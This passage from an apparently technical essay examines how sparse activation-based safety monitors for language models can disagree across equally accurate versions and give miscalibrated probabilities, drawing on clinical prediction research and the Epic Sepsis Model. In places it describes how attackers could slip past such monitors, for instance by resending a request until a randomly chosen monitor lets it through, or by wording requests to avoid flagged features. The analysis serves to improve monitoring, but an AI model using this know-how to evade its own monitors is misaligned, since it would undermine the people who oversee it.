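A clinic that treats everyone above 50% would treat only one of the 27 kinds of patient differently after switching cards. At a cut-off of 30%, it would treat two kinds differently. The 50-year-old would get treatment only under the alternative card, and a patient under 45 with none of the listed signs would get it only under the original (35.2% on the original, 27.8% on the alternative). The number of conflicting decisions therefore depends on the threshold as well as the models.

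With enough of the kinds of patients the cards disagree about, doctors could find out which card is closer to the truth. If 23% of the lesions in patients like the 50-year-old turned out to be malignant, the alternative card would be wrong about them. Each card's AUROC averages over all patients, so it doesn't show this kind of error.

### Predictions that depend on the sample

A Rashomon set keeps the data fixed and varies the model, but the data could also have been different. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, asked how much a patient's predicted risk depends on which patients happened to be in the study. Their data covered 40,830 people who had had a heart attack, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days. They fitted a model with eight predictors, then used bootstrapping, which meant drawing random samples of the same size from the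 data, with repeats allowed, and refitting the model on each one using every step of the original method.

With all 40,830 patients, the refitted models agreed closely. If the original model predicted a 20% risk for a patient, the others predicted between about 15% and 25%. Riley and colleagues then repeated this with 500 randomly chosen patients, 35 of whom had died. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% could then get anywhere from about 0% to 80% from the other models.

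A researcher who looked only at AUROC would have missed this problem. The model built from 500 patients had an AUROC of 0.82, slightly higher than the 0.80 for the model built from the full data, and the refitted small-sample models mostly stayed between 0.77 and 0.82.

Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, distinguish four levels at which predictions can be stable: the average risk, the distribution of risks, the risks of subgroups, and the risks of individuals. In a simulation with one useful predictor and ten useless ones, they fitted 1,000 models, each to a new sample of 100 people. The average predicted risk was usually between 42% and 58%, which is tolerable, but predictions for one person with a true risk of about 50% ranged from 14% to 85%.

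Monitor builders often work with samples of this size. Riley and colleagues calculate that the heart-attack model needed at least 7 deaths for each candidate predictor, but the small study had only about 4. A builder with 900 harmful prompts and 16,384 candidate features has about 0.05 harmful prompts per candidate. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because harmful requests are much easier to recognise than patients who are about to die. Still, the chosen features could easily change from sample to sample. Riley and Collins note that even with an L1 penalty, the selection of predictors is unstable when they are highly correlated.

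### Seventy-eight scores for prisoners

Many different scores can also agree most of the time. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. Using records of about 17,500 releases, they searched for sparse models with whole-number weights, the same form as a clinical points score. They kept 78 models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups.

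The weights in these models varied widely, but two models picked at random gave the same answer for a random prisoner 91% of the time. All 78 models gave the same answer for about 70% of prisoners. Most of the rest had totals close to the decision threshold.

Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements helped produce this agreement. They allowed only weights under which rehabilitation lowers a prisoner's score, and searched for models with small gaps between groups. Marx and colleagues had required only low error. If this explanation is right, a monitor builder could reduce conflict by adding sensible rules to the search, such as forbidding positive points for a security-training feature. Even so, the choice between equally good models could have changed the prediction for 30% of the 1,881 releases in the test set, or more than 500 people.

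### The evidence on monitors

As of December 2026, there appear to be no published measurements of ambiguity or discrepancy for activation probes or SAE-based monitors, though some may exist. The closest study concerns classifiers that moderate online comments. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to detect toxic text 40 times, changing only the random seed, and kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published one. At least two of the 35 disagreed on 34.2% of test texts. For 16 versions of another model, the figure was 23.9%.

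These percentages depend on how disagreement was counted and which texts were tested. Gomez and colleagues counted a text if any two versions disagreed, which can give a higher number than counting only disagreements with one chosen version. Two versions picked at random disagreed on only 8.3% of texts for the first model and 6.9% for the second. Several of the test sets were deliberately difficult. On one of them, even the best published classifier was right only 58% of the time, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

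The versions sometimes disagreed even on texts that every human annotator had labelled the same way, so difficulty doesn't explain all the conflicts. Conflicts were also more common for texts that mentioned LGBTQ topics than for misogynistic or misandrist ones, so an average over all texts would hide who is most affected.

For activation probes, the closest evidence comes from running the same probe under different conditions. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three open language models and checked whether their verdicts changed with the number of texts processed together or the numerical precision. When a probe read the end of the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed. When it read text the model was writing, 2.8% changed, mainly because small rounding differences had led the model to write different words.

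Even 0.076% would be 760 verdicts in a million. But Khatri held the probe's weights fixed and did not retrain with other seeds, so the study gives little evidence of how much two separately trained probes would disagree. Its most useful finding is that overall accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right largely cancel out.

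### Why sparse monitors have so many rivals

Suppose a monitor has eight features, and the dictionary contains three interchangeable versions of each, such as three features that all respond to urgency. The builder can then choose among $3^8 = 6{,}561$ monitors with the same points. Varying the points would give many more. The builder also chose the dictionary, and another training run would have produced one with partly different features.

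Many monitors can fit equally well and still give few conflicting verdicts. If the three versions of each feature are active on exactly the same requests, all 6,561 monitors give the same verdicts. If two versions of each feature differ on 1% of requests, independently of the other features, swapping all eight changes at least one item on about 7.7% of requests, and only some of these changes will move a total across the threshold.

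Short tables make such crossings more likely because each item makes up so much of the total. Suppose the phishing monitor flags totals of 5 or more. A request that asks for login details (4 points) while posing as a bank (3 points) scores 7. If the builder swaps in a login feature that misses this request, the total falls to 3 and the request gets through. A dense probe adds up thousands of small terms, so a slight change in one of them rarely matters. Different dense probes can also fit about equally well, since a new sample of data will shift the weights. But a dense logistic probe with a standard penalty on squared weights has a single best solution for any given training set, so the random seed should make almost no difference.

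This matters more when harmful and harmless requests overlap in the data. Watson-Daniels and colleagues saw ambiguity rise from 1% to 21% as they made two classes of artificial data overlap more. Unusual cases near the boundary were especially likely to get conflicting predictions. Ambiguity may be low on familiar kinds of harmful request, since probes can separate those almost perfectly. It could be much higher on new styles of attack, where sparse probes have done worse, so measuring it only on familiar requests could give a misleadingly low number.

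### Same verdict, different reasons

Two monitors can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, call this decision-basis multiplicity. They trained neural networks on standard datasets in groups of 100, varying one source of randomness within each group. They then measured how many networks performed almost equally well, how often these disagreed, and whether those that agreed relied on the same parts of the input. The three measures did not rise and fall together. Varying the starting weights often left fewer networks that performed almost equally well, and these disagreed more. Varying the order of the training data tended to leave more such networks, with less disagreement among them.

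In the phishing case, one table might flag a message because it asks for login details, and a rival might flag it because it impersonates a bank and sounds urgent. Ambiguity for this message is zero because both tables flag it. But a customer whose account has been blocked would get a different explanation from each table and would have to challenge different facts. If the customer proved that the message never asked for login details, the first table would no longer support the decision, but the rival still would.

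A points table shows exactly which items added points to a request's score, so this problem is easy to measure. For each request that two tables both flag, the builder can list the items that added points in each table and calculate what share of them appear on both lists. If the tables use different dictionaries, someone first has to decide which features stand for the same concept. When the share is low, the verdicts may still be right, but the company should present the items as the reasons a particular table flagged the request, not as the reasons the request is dangerous.

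### Building a set of rivals

To measure multiplicity, the builder first has to define "equally good". For live traffic, the share of harmful requests caught at a fixed false-positive rate is a better criterion than error rate, with each monitor's threshold set to give that rate. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is wrong only 0.01% of the time, so it would belong to almost any Rashomon set defined by error rate.

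Marx and colleagues advise choosing the margin so that the set is likely to include the model that would do best in use. In practice, this means basing the margin on the test's uncertainty. If a monitor catches 90% of 500 harmful prompts, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. Other monitors that catch 88% or more could easily be just as good, so a two-point margin would be reasonable.

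The builder then needs rival monitors from several sources. FasterRisk supplies a pool of alternative tables, but its limit on loss is loose, so the builder must check each one against the margin. The builder can produce more rivals by resampling the training data and repeating the whole process, including shortlisting the features. Riley and colleagues recommend at least 200 resamples. The builder can also vary the seed for any random step, such as splitting the data, and should repeat some of the fits with features from a second dictionary. Most of this takes little compute, since the builder can store the features for each training prompt and reuse them.

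Resampling is the step to keep if time is short. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) compared sets of decision trees trained on identical data with sets trained on varied data. Those trained on identical data missed many of the conflicting predictions, even in an artificial test with 10,000 models. When both the data and the settings varied, small sets did surprisingly well. On the COMPAS data, 500 trees gave an ambiguity of 0.48, against 0.52 for the complete Rashomon set of more than two million.

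Sampling rival models worked much worse for Marx and colleagues. Their 1,100 models gave an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7% on the COMPAS data, when the true figures were 44% and 17%. But those models differed only in the strength of their penalties and all used the same training data, which Frohnapfel and colleagues advise against. The two studies also used different kinds of model, and nobody has repeated the comparison with points tables. Any conflicts found in a sample are real, but the sample may miss others, so a builder should report the result as a minimum.

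Frohnapfel and colleagues also propose the conflict ratio, a measure for single cases. It is the share of near-equal models that disagree with the majority, so it runs from 0, when all agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. The conflict ratio distinguishes a request that one model in 200 classifies differently from one that splits the models in half, whereas ambiguity counts the two equally.

### A worked example

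In an example with invented numbers, the builder of the phishing monitor produces 250 rivals, and 180 of them are within the margin. The builder runs all of them on 1,000 new prompts, half of them harmful, and counts how many rivals disagree with the chosen monitor on each prompt.

| Share of rivals that disagree | Prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 880 |
| Under 5% | 70 |
| 5% to 25% | 35 |
| Over 25% | 15 |

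At least one rival disagrees with the chosen monitor on each of 120 prompts out of 1,000, so ambiguity is 12%. The rival that differs most from the chosen monitor changes 40 verdicts, so discrepancy is 4%. The average rival changes about 12. Since no rival changes more than 40, the 120 conflicts must come from at least three rivals.

If the company replaces the monitor with one of the 180 rivals, it should expect about 1% of verdicts on such prompts to change, and at most 4%. If a user asks whether some equally good monitor would have decided differently, the answer is yes for 12% of prompts. For the 15 prompts in the last row, the verdict depends heavily on which monitor the company picked.

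The 12% doesn't apply to live traffic, where nearly all requests are harmless and most are nothing like phishing. Counting disagreements requires no labels, so the builder can run the rival monitors on a random sample of real requests and see how often they disagree. If they disagree on 0.3% of requests, a service with a million requests a day would have 3,000 disputed ones. The builder should also count disagreements separately by language and type of user, because the studies of courts and comment moderation both found that disagreements affected some groups much more than others.

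### Arbitrary decisions or a wider choice

Gomez and colleagues compare a classifier whose verdict depends on the random seed to a judge who decides cases by tossing a coin. They argue that such a verdict violates procedural fairness even when it is right, because no rule produced it. Marx and colleagues conclude that people whose predictions depend on the choice of model should have a say in that choice and be able to contest the result.

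Others see this as an opportunity, because if hundreds of monitors catch phishing equally well, the builder can pick the one that works best in French, has the most stable features or treats groups most evenly, with almost no loss in detection. Singh and Castillo searched among models within one point of the best on the Catalan prison data, and reduced the largest gap in error rates between groups to 5% or less on new cases.

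A second criterion may not settle the choice among monitors that fit equally well. When Marx and colleagues used a fairness criterion to choose among near-equal models on the COMPAS data, 102 models still tied within one point, so the final choice remained arbitrary. Picking the best scorer from many monitors can also reward luck. If 180 equally good monitors are each tested with a standard error of 1.3 points, the best result could be more than 3 points too high by chance alone, though less if the monitors make many of the same mistakes. The builder needs a fresh test set to confirm that the winner is better. A company could also use its freedom to choose among these monitors to pick one that flags its largest customers less often.

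The case for treating multiplicity as an opportunity is strongest before a monitor is deployed, when the builder can write down the selection rule before seeing the candidates' results. It doesn't help a user whose request the chosen monitor has just blocked. How much the arbitrary choice of monitor matters then depends on what a flag does. It does little harm if a flag only sends the conversation to a second classifier, but if a flag closes an account, the company should know whether its other equally good monitors would have raised the same flag.

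### Handling disputed cases

The most direct way to reduce the conflict is to use more data. In the heart-attack study, increasing the number of patients from 500 to 40,830 narrowed the range for a 20% risk from about 80 points to about 10. A larger test set also helps because it justifies a smaller margin, which rules out more competing monitors.

Another option is to combine the rival monitors' verdicts by vote. This usually makes verdicts more stable, but there is no longer one short table to review. Five tables with eight items each have up to 40 items between them, too many to check by hand. Riley and colleagues point out that averaging over many models reduces instability but doesn't remove it.

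Choosing a rival monitor at random for each request is a poor defense against attackers, although it would treat everyone alike in one sense. If 10% of the rivals let a harmful request through, an attacker who sends it 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

Singh and Castillo prefer to give each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the 78 models assigns, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. Of the options they tried, which included voting and random choice, this had the highest balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on people who reoffended and on those who didn't. Compared with single models fitted without the fairness search, it cut the false-positive rate from 43.0% to 27.8% but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. Raising a single model's threshold would also reduce false positives and miss more reoffenders,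 so the benefit may have little to do with having many models. Singh and Castillo attribute part of the benefit to the training data, which was missing many people who had not reoffended.

The same rule would be dangerous in a phishing monitor. A request would get through if any one of 180 tables cleared it, so an attacker would need to evade only one. Flagging a request if any table flagged it would be safer but would produce many more false alarms. Which error is worse depends on the harm. When the tables disagree, a company might reasonably clear the request in a spam monitor but flag it in a bioweapons monitor.

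The remaining option is to send disputed cases to a person or another model. Watson-Daniels and colleagues note that if a model abstains whenever at least one rival conflicts with it, the share of abstentions equals the ambiguity. In the invented example, this would send 120 of the 1,000 prompts for review, including 70 that hardly any rival disputes. Reviewing only prompts with a high conflict ratio is more practical, and Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend human oversight for highly conflicted cases. If a company reviewed only prompts on which more than 25% of rivals disagree, it would have 15 to read. It could first pass these to a dense probe, which is probably more accurate than any of the sparse rivals and doesn't depend on the same features.

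Running extra tables takes little compute once the SAE has produced the features, so a company could keep about 20 rival monitors alongside the chosen one and calculate a conflict ratio for every request. But they can all agree and still be wrong. Monitors built from the same dictionary all lack any feature it lacks, and a harmful request that they all miss will never reach a reviewer.

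## Turning the score into a probability

The rival phishing tables can all give the same wrong probability, because the builder fitted every one of them to data in which half the requests were harmful. On a service where phishing is rare, the risks they give would all be far too high. Doctors have had the same problem with scores that ranked patients well, and medical statisticians have worked out how to detect and correct it.

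### How clinicians test calibration

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last. The lowest, mean calibration, only requires the average predicted risk to match the share of cases in which the event happened. If a monitor's average predicted risk is 5% and 1% of requests are harmful, it overestimates risk overall. But a useless monitor that gave every request a 1% risk would pass.

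Weak calibration also requires the risks to have the right spread. To check it, a statistician fits a small regression that predicts the true outcome from the log-odds of the predicted risk $\hat{p}$:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,\log\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}}$$

Here $P$ is the true probability and $b$ is the calibration slope, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.63 and no other error, the true probability is 80% when the prediction is 90%, and 20% when the prediction is 10%. A slope above 1 means the predictions are not extreme enough. The calibration intercept is the value of $a$ when $b$ is fixed at 1, and it should be 0. An intercept of −1 means the predictions are too high, so the true probability is 27% when the prediction is 50%.

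Moderate calibration requires every predicted risk to match the observed frequency. A calibration curve tests this by plotting observed frequency against predicted risk. The curve can reveal errors that the intercept and slope average out, such as risks that are right at both ends and too high in the middle. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum for the curve of 200 cases with the event and 200 without. The phishing points table has only 13 possible totals, so its curve can be written as a short list giving the predicted risk and observed frequency for each total.

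The highest level, strong calibration, requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of inputs. Van Calster and colleagues call this utopian, but a short table makes it easier to look for the worst failures. In the phishing table, two combinations add up to 7. One is a request for login details that impersonates an institution. The other adds urgency and a request for defensive advice, as in the worried bank customer's message. Suppose a balanced test set has 90 requests of the first kind, 86 of them phishing, and 10 of the second kind, 2 of them phishing. The table's 88% matches the overall rate of 88 in 100, but it is far too high for requests like the customer's, of which only 20% are phishing.

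A good AUROC guarantees none of these four levels, because it measures only ranking. For example, two British scores, NICE Framingham and QRISK2, estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In a validation study of 2 million patients in the United Kingdom, NICE Framingham had an AUROC of 0.776 and QRISK2 had 0.771, so Framingham ranked patients very slightly better. But Framingham overestimated their risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and QRISK2 only 110. Van Calster and colleagues use this example to argue that a score with a lower AUROC can be more useful.

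### Why a sparse monitor's probabilities go wrong

The largest error usually comes from training on balanced classes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, built each safety monitor from up to 1,000 examples, half of them positive where possible. Such an even split is typical. A logistic model fitted to such data gives probabilities as if half of all requests were harmful.

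A small clinical study, *An interpretable machine learning model for MRI-based morphological classification*, shows the same effect in reverse. Its model was trained to detect protruding or extruded spinal discs, which 74% of the participants had, but the training gave both classes equal weight. The log-odds of 74% are 1.05 and those of 50% are 0, so the predicted log-odds should have been about 1.05 too low. The calibration intercept, which estimates this shortfall, was 0.999.

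Fitting can leave the predicted risks too close together or too spread out. A strong L1 penalty shrinks the weights, which pushes the calibration slope above 1. Overfitting pushes it below 1, because a feature picked from 16,384 candidates probably looked better in the training data than it really is. The two errors may partly cancel, but the builder can't rely on that.

Rounding the weights adds a smaller error. The phishing monitor's original decimal weights give an urgent request that impersonates an institution a risk of 67%. Plain rounding would change this to 50%, but the finished table, which uses the multiplier that Liu and colleagues built into FasterRisk, gives 66%.

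Synthetic training data tends to make predictions too extreme, since generated examples are often clearer than real ones. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write conversations with high or low stakes and rate each from 1 to 10. They then removed everything rated 4 to 7. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the ambiguous examples that would train a probe to give middling probabilities.

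The monitor's probability is the chance that a labeller following the company's policy would call a request harmful. If the company relaxes that policy, the probability becomes wrong even if the traffic stays the same. Stroke scores have no close parallel to this problem, because whether a patient has a stroke doesn't depend on a policy.

Oldfield and colleagues saw this problem when they tested their probes on ToxicChat, where about 7% of prompts are toxic. Only 33% of the prompts their linear probe flagged were labeled toxic. They attribute this mainly to different definitions of harm. For example, their more complex probes flagged a request for bikini wallpapers, which isn't labeled toxic in ToxicChat. But prevalence probably matters at least as much. The linear probe caught 79% of toxic prompts and flagged 12.5% of the others. With the same error rates on a balanced set, 86% of its flags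 would have been correct.

### Correcting for prevalence

If only the prevalence has changed, the correction is a single addition. Let $\pi_{\text{train}}$ be the share of harmful requests in the training data and $\pi_{\text{live}}$ the share in real traffic. The corrected risk $p'$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{live}}}{1-\pi_{\text{live}}} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}}{1-\pi_{\text{train}}}$$

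This follows from Bayes' rule, in which the odds that a request is harmful equal the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. In balanced data the prior odds are 1, so the model's odds depend only on the evidence. A total of 7 gives odds of 7.4 to 1, or a probability of 88%, so this total is 7.4 times as common among phishing requests as among harmless ones.

Now suppose that one live request in 1,000 is phishing. The prior odds are 1 to 999, so a total of 7 gives odds of 7.4 to 999, or a risk of about 0.7%. In the formula, the correction subtracts 6.9 from the log-odds of every request.

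| Total | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if half are phishing | 6.5% | 20.9% | 50.0% | 66.1% | 79.1% | 88.1% | 96.6% |
| Risk if 1 in 1,000 is phishing | 0.007% | 0.03% | 0.10% | 0.19% | 0.38% | 0.73% | 2.7% |

The points stay the same and only the bottom row changes. Even the highest possible total now means a risk of 2.7%, because five items don't provide enough evidence to offset such a low base rate.

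The company also has to find out how common phishing is. If it labels 20,000 random requests and finds 20 phishing attempts, the true rate could easily be 1.5 times higher or lower. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) mentions a method from 2018 that needs no new labels. In its simplest form, it works backwards from the share of requests that the monitor flags:

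$$\pi_{\text{live}} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{share of harmful requests caught} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

This way of estimating prevalence works poorly for rare harms. If a monitor catches 90% of phishing, has a false-positive rate of 1% and flags 1.09% of traffic, the estimated prevalence is about one in 1,000. If the false-positive rate is actually 1.05%, the estimate falls by more than half.

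### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that harmful live requests activate the features as often as harmful training requests did, and that the same holds for harmless requests. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) states this assumption for a tool that predicts antibiotic resistance before laboratory results arrive. The tool's web application lets a hospital enter the local rate of resistance and adjusts every prediction to match.

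The assumption failed badly for a heart model that Van Calster and colleagues discuss. Researchers built the model on 5,677 patients with chest pain, 31% of whom had blocked coronary arteries. In Innsbruck, Austria, 44% of the patients did, so the prevalence correction would have raised everyone's log-odds by 0.56. But the model already overestimated risk in Innsbruck, with a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, and the correction would have increased the overestimation. Patients with the disease, patients without it, or both must have differed between the two settings.

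A monitor builder who follows good advice on training data will probably break the assumption too. The phishing monitor's harmless examples include genuine bank letters and security exercises, but most live traffic does not resemble them. Suppose requests like these make up only 2% of harmless traffic and the other 98% never score 7. A score of 7 is then 50 times rarer among live harmless requests than among the harmless training examples, and the true risk at that score is about 27% instead of 0.7%. Attackers can cause the opposite error by wording their requests to avoid the features.

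The most direct check is to label live requests with the same score. If the builder labels 100 random requests that scored 7, about one should be a phishing attempt if the risk is 0.7%, and about 27 if it is 27%. Random sampling from all traffic would require far more labels, about 200,000 to find the 200 positive cases suggested for a calibration curve.

### Calibration of guard models and probes

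Most of the evidence on monitors concerns guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into groups by confidence, then average the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

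Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. Confidence usually means confidence in the predicted verdict, so a request with a 2% risk counts as "safe" with 98% confidence.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets. Even the best had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on replies. Most were overconfident, making the bulk of their predictions with over 90% confidence. On a set of jailbreaks, WildGuard classified prompts with an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

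Newer guard models have the same problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guard models. Qwen3Guard 8B ranked unsafe examples best but came eighth on calibration, with an average ECE of 13.8% that varied from 3% on one dataset to 27% on another. The paper's own model had the lowest average ECE, at 8.8%.

Results for activation probes vary even more. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports an ECE of at most 1%. Oldfield and colleagues found their probes reasonably well calibrated on test data from the same collection as the training data. The probes in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) judge whether medical statements are correct. They ranked the statements well but had an average ECE of 34%. Nobody appears to have measured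 the calibration of a points table built from SAE features.

These figures come from datasets in which unsafe examples are far more common than in live traffic. ECE provides very little information when positives are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that gives every request a risk of 0.1% has an ECE of zero but does not separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

ECE can also hide a serious error in the few cases that matter. Suppose a monitor gives 2,000 out of a million requests an 88% risk of phishing, only 15 of those 2,000 are phishing, and every other probability is perfect. The error for those 2,000 is 87 percentage points, but they are only 0.2% of the traffic, so the ECE is 0.17%. Comparing counts is more informative, because it shows that the monitor predicted 1,760 phishing attempts among these requests when there were 15.

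ECE can fail to reveal confident mistakes, even on ordinary benchmarks. In the comparison by Lek and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard had almost the same ECE, 12.7% and 12.6%. But their average logistic loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, was 1.69 for Llama Guard 4 and 0.50 for NemoGuard.

### Three ways to recalibrate

The simplest repair changes only the intercept. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) adds the same number to every log-odds, chosen so that the average predicted risk matches the share of positives in a small labelled sample. Unlike the prevalence formula, this also corrects the average when the features behave differently in the new setting, but it can't correct the slope.

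Platt scaling fits both $a$ and $b$ in the calibration equation, then uses the result as the new risk. This also leaves the points unchanged and alters only the printed percentages. If the phishing monitor had a slope of 0.63, the builder would replace the multiplier of 1.5 with 1.5/0.63, or about 2.4, and adjust the intercept. Each extra point would then multiply the odds by 1.52 instead of 1.95. The builder can fit $b$ on a sample with extra phishing requests, provided those requests are typical of live ones, and correct the intercept for prevalence afterwards.

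Isotonic regression drops the formula and uses the observed frequency at each total, requiring only that risk never fall as the total rises. If 70% of requests with 5 points were phishing but only 60% of those with 6, it would merge the two groups and give them the same risk. This can correct a curve of any rising shape, but every total needs enough cases. If none of 300 requests with 2 points were phishing, isotonic regression might give that total a risk of zero, although the true risk could be as high as 1%.

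| Method | Labelled data needed | What happens to the points table |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept correction | Known prevalence, or a random sample with a few dozen positives | Points stay, percentages change |
| Platt scaling | Roughly a hundred or more of each class | Points stay, percentages change |
| Isotonic regression | Dozens of positives at each important total | Points stay, a list of frequencies replaces the formula |
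| Refitting the weights | A new training set | Points change, so people must review the table again |

The amounts of data are rough guides. Too little data can leave probes poorly calibrated even after recalibration, as happened with the medical probes. Platt scaling reduced their average ECE from 34% to 13.5%, but isotonic regression reduced it only to 23%, probably because it overfitted. Even after Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 test conditions had an ECE above 5%.

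The source of the data matters as much as the amount. Liu, Huang and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which adjusts the slope but not the intercept, choosing the adjustment on one dataset and applying it to the others. WildGuard's ECE on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and the ECE of another guard model, MD-Judge, rose from 11.4% to 14.5% on replies. Temperature scaling also leaves a prediction of 50% at 50%, so it can't correct for prevalence.

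*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) proves that methods like these, which keep cases in the same order, can't improve the trade-off between catching true cases and raising false alarms. If a builder's table gives a probability of 2.7% at most, the builder would need better features to find near-certain phishing, because recalibrating the table can't do it.

### When a monitor needs probabilities

Many monitors don't need probabilities. If a company sends the highest-scoring 0.1% of requests to a stronger classifier, only the order of the scores matters. McKenzie and colleagues also relied on ranking because their probes were imperfectly calibrated. They forwarded the cases nearest the middle of the ranking rather than those with a probability near 50%.

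A ranking still needs enough distinct scores to set a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model that reasons before it answers, and 99.8% of its scores are zero or one. When the researchers limited its false-positive rate to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. A threshold may also not work on new text. For one of the language models in the medical study, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on writing style.

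People need probabilities when they have to weigh a risk against something else. A company might compare the harm of blocking a customer with the harm of a successful attack, or decide whether a reviewer should read a possible phishing request before a possible bioweapons request. It might also add up the probabilities to estimate how many attacks it receives each month. This need is more common in medicine because patients use their own risk to make decisions. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of couples who start fertility treatment with false hope because a model overestimated their chance of a birth.

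A reviewer who sees "88%" beside a customer's message may treat the customer as a probable criminal. Until the company has labelled some live traffic, the monitor should show either the total without a percentage or a note that this total was 7.4 times as common among the phishing examples as among the harmless ones.

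## Setting the alarm threshold

Whether a monitor shows a probability or only a total, someone has to choose the score at which it raises an alarm. A monitor can have a respectable AUROC and still have no good threshold. A well-documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

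Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software, built the first version of its sepsis model as a logistic regression with a penalty on the weights, the same family of models as a sparse monitor. It gave each patient a new score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and each hospital chose the score that triggered an alert. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health policy institute, puts its AUROC there at only 0.63. With alerts at scores of 6 or more, the results were:

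| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it caught, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, so there were about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

Epic's own evaluation identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could do well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered at the same hospital. The AUROC was 0.87 with every score up to discharge, 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for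 sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, with only the scores from before the first sign of treatment.

Epic replied that the researchers had set the threshold low, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. But Kamran and colleagues note that 6 is within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms, but the model was already missing two-thirds of cases. Michigan's results weren't unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and got an AUROC of 0.65.

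A fixed threshold can also start to produce far more alarms when the patients change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained. Updating a language model can similarly shift a monitor's scores.

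In 2022, Epic released a second version that is built from decision trees and that hospitals can tune to their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. This time the AUROC was close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. For each health system, they then found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

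| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | Sepsis rate | False-positive rate | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37 to catch the same share of sepsis cases, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

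### False alarms when harm is rare

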